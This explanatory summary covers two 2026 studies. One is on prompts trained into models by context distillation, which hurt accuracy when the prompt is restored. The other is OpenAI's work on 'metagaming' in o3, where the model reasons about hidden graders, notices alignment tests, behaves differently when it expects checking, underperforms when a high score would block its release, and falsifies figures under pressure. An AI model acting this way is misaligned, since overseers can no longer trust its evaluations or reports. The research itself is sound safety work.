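In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used on-policy context distillation to train prompts into models, then tested the models with and without those prompts. In 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and often turned correct answers into wrong ones. A small Llama model answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without the prompt and 65.3% with it. Of the questions it had answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong when the prompt was restored.

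The four models that had learned a prompt for recognising hateful or harmful text lost between 4.8% and 7.5% of their correct answers in this way. The worst result came from a simple navigation game, in which 41.2% of wins became losses. The model chose its moves partly at random, so it would have lost some of those games on a second attempt anyway. Its overall win rate fell from 63.8% to 52.6%.

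Ordinary context distillation trains only the model's behaviour without the prompt, so nothing controls what happens when the prompt comes back. Wang and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

KL( *p*θ(· | *x*) ‖ *p*_teacher(· | *c*, *x*) ) + β KL( *p*θ(· | *x*) ‖ *p*θ(· | *c*, *x*) ).

Here *x* is the request, *c* is the prompt, and β sets the strength of the second term. The first term is the usual one for on-policy context distillation. The second, which is new, trains the prompted student to match the unprompted student, whose probabilities stay fixed in this term.

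The second term also limits how much the prompt can change the results. On average, restoring the prompt can change the probability of a correct answer by at most the square root of half the average divergence. For example, if the average divergence is 0.02, the average change is at most 10 percentage points.

The new loss reduced the share of spoiled answers in 12 of the 14 combinations. For the Llama model and the medical questions, the share fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. The method can hurt performance if the prompt is still useful after training. In one game, it reduced the prompted model's win rate from 86.5% to 70.1%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

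Removing a prompt is easier than removing a model's belief that someone is checking its work. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues observed that OpenAI's o3 sometimes said a scenario looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. In a 2026 follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities. The share of alignment tests in which the model made such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during that training, before any safety training.

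"Metagaming" is a broader habit of reasoning about graders, monitors or rewards that aren't part of the scenario. In one example, a model told not to use code considers whether anyone could find out if it did, decides that they could, and obeys. That answer would pass a filter, but the reasoning suggests that the model might have used code if it had expected nobody to notice.

Safety training did not reliably remove the habit. OpenAI compared o3 near the end of its abilities training with the released version, which had also received safety training.

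| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a programming task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Doing its best when a high score would block its release | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Recording honest figures despite pressure to falsify them | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row could mean that the model learned to be honest about the figures or that it learned to stop mentioning the checks it expects. OpenAI can't yet tell which. A more direct test would be to convince a model that no monitor is running and see whether it still behaves well, but a model that has learned to suspect hidden graders may not be convinced.
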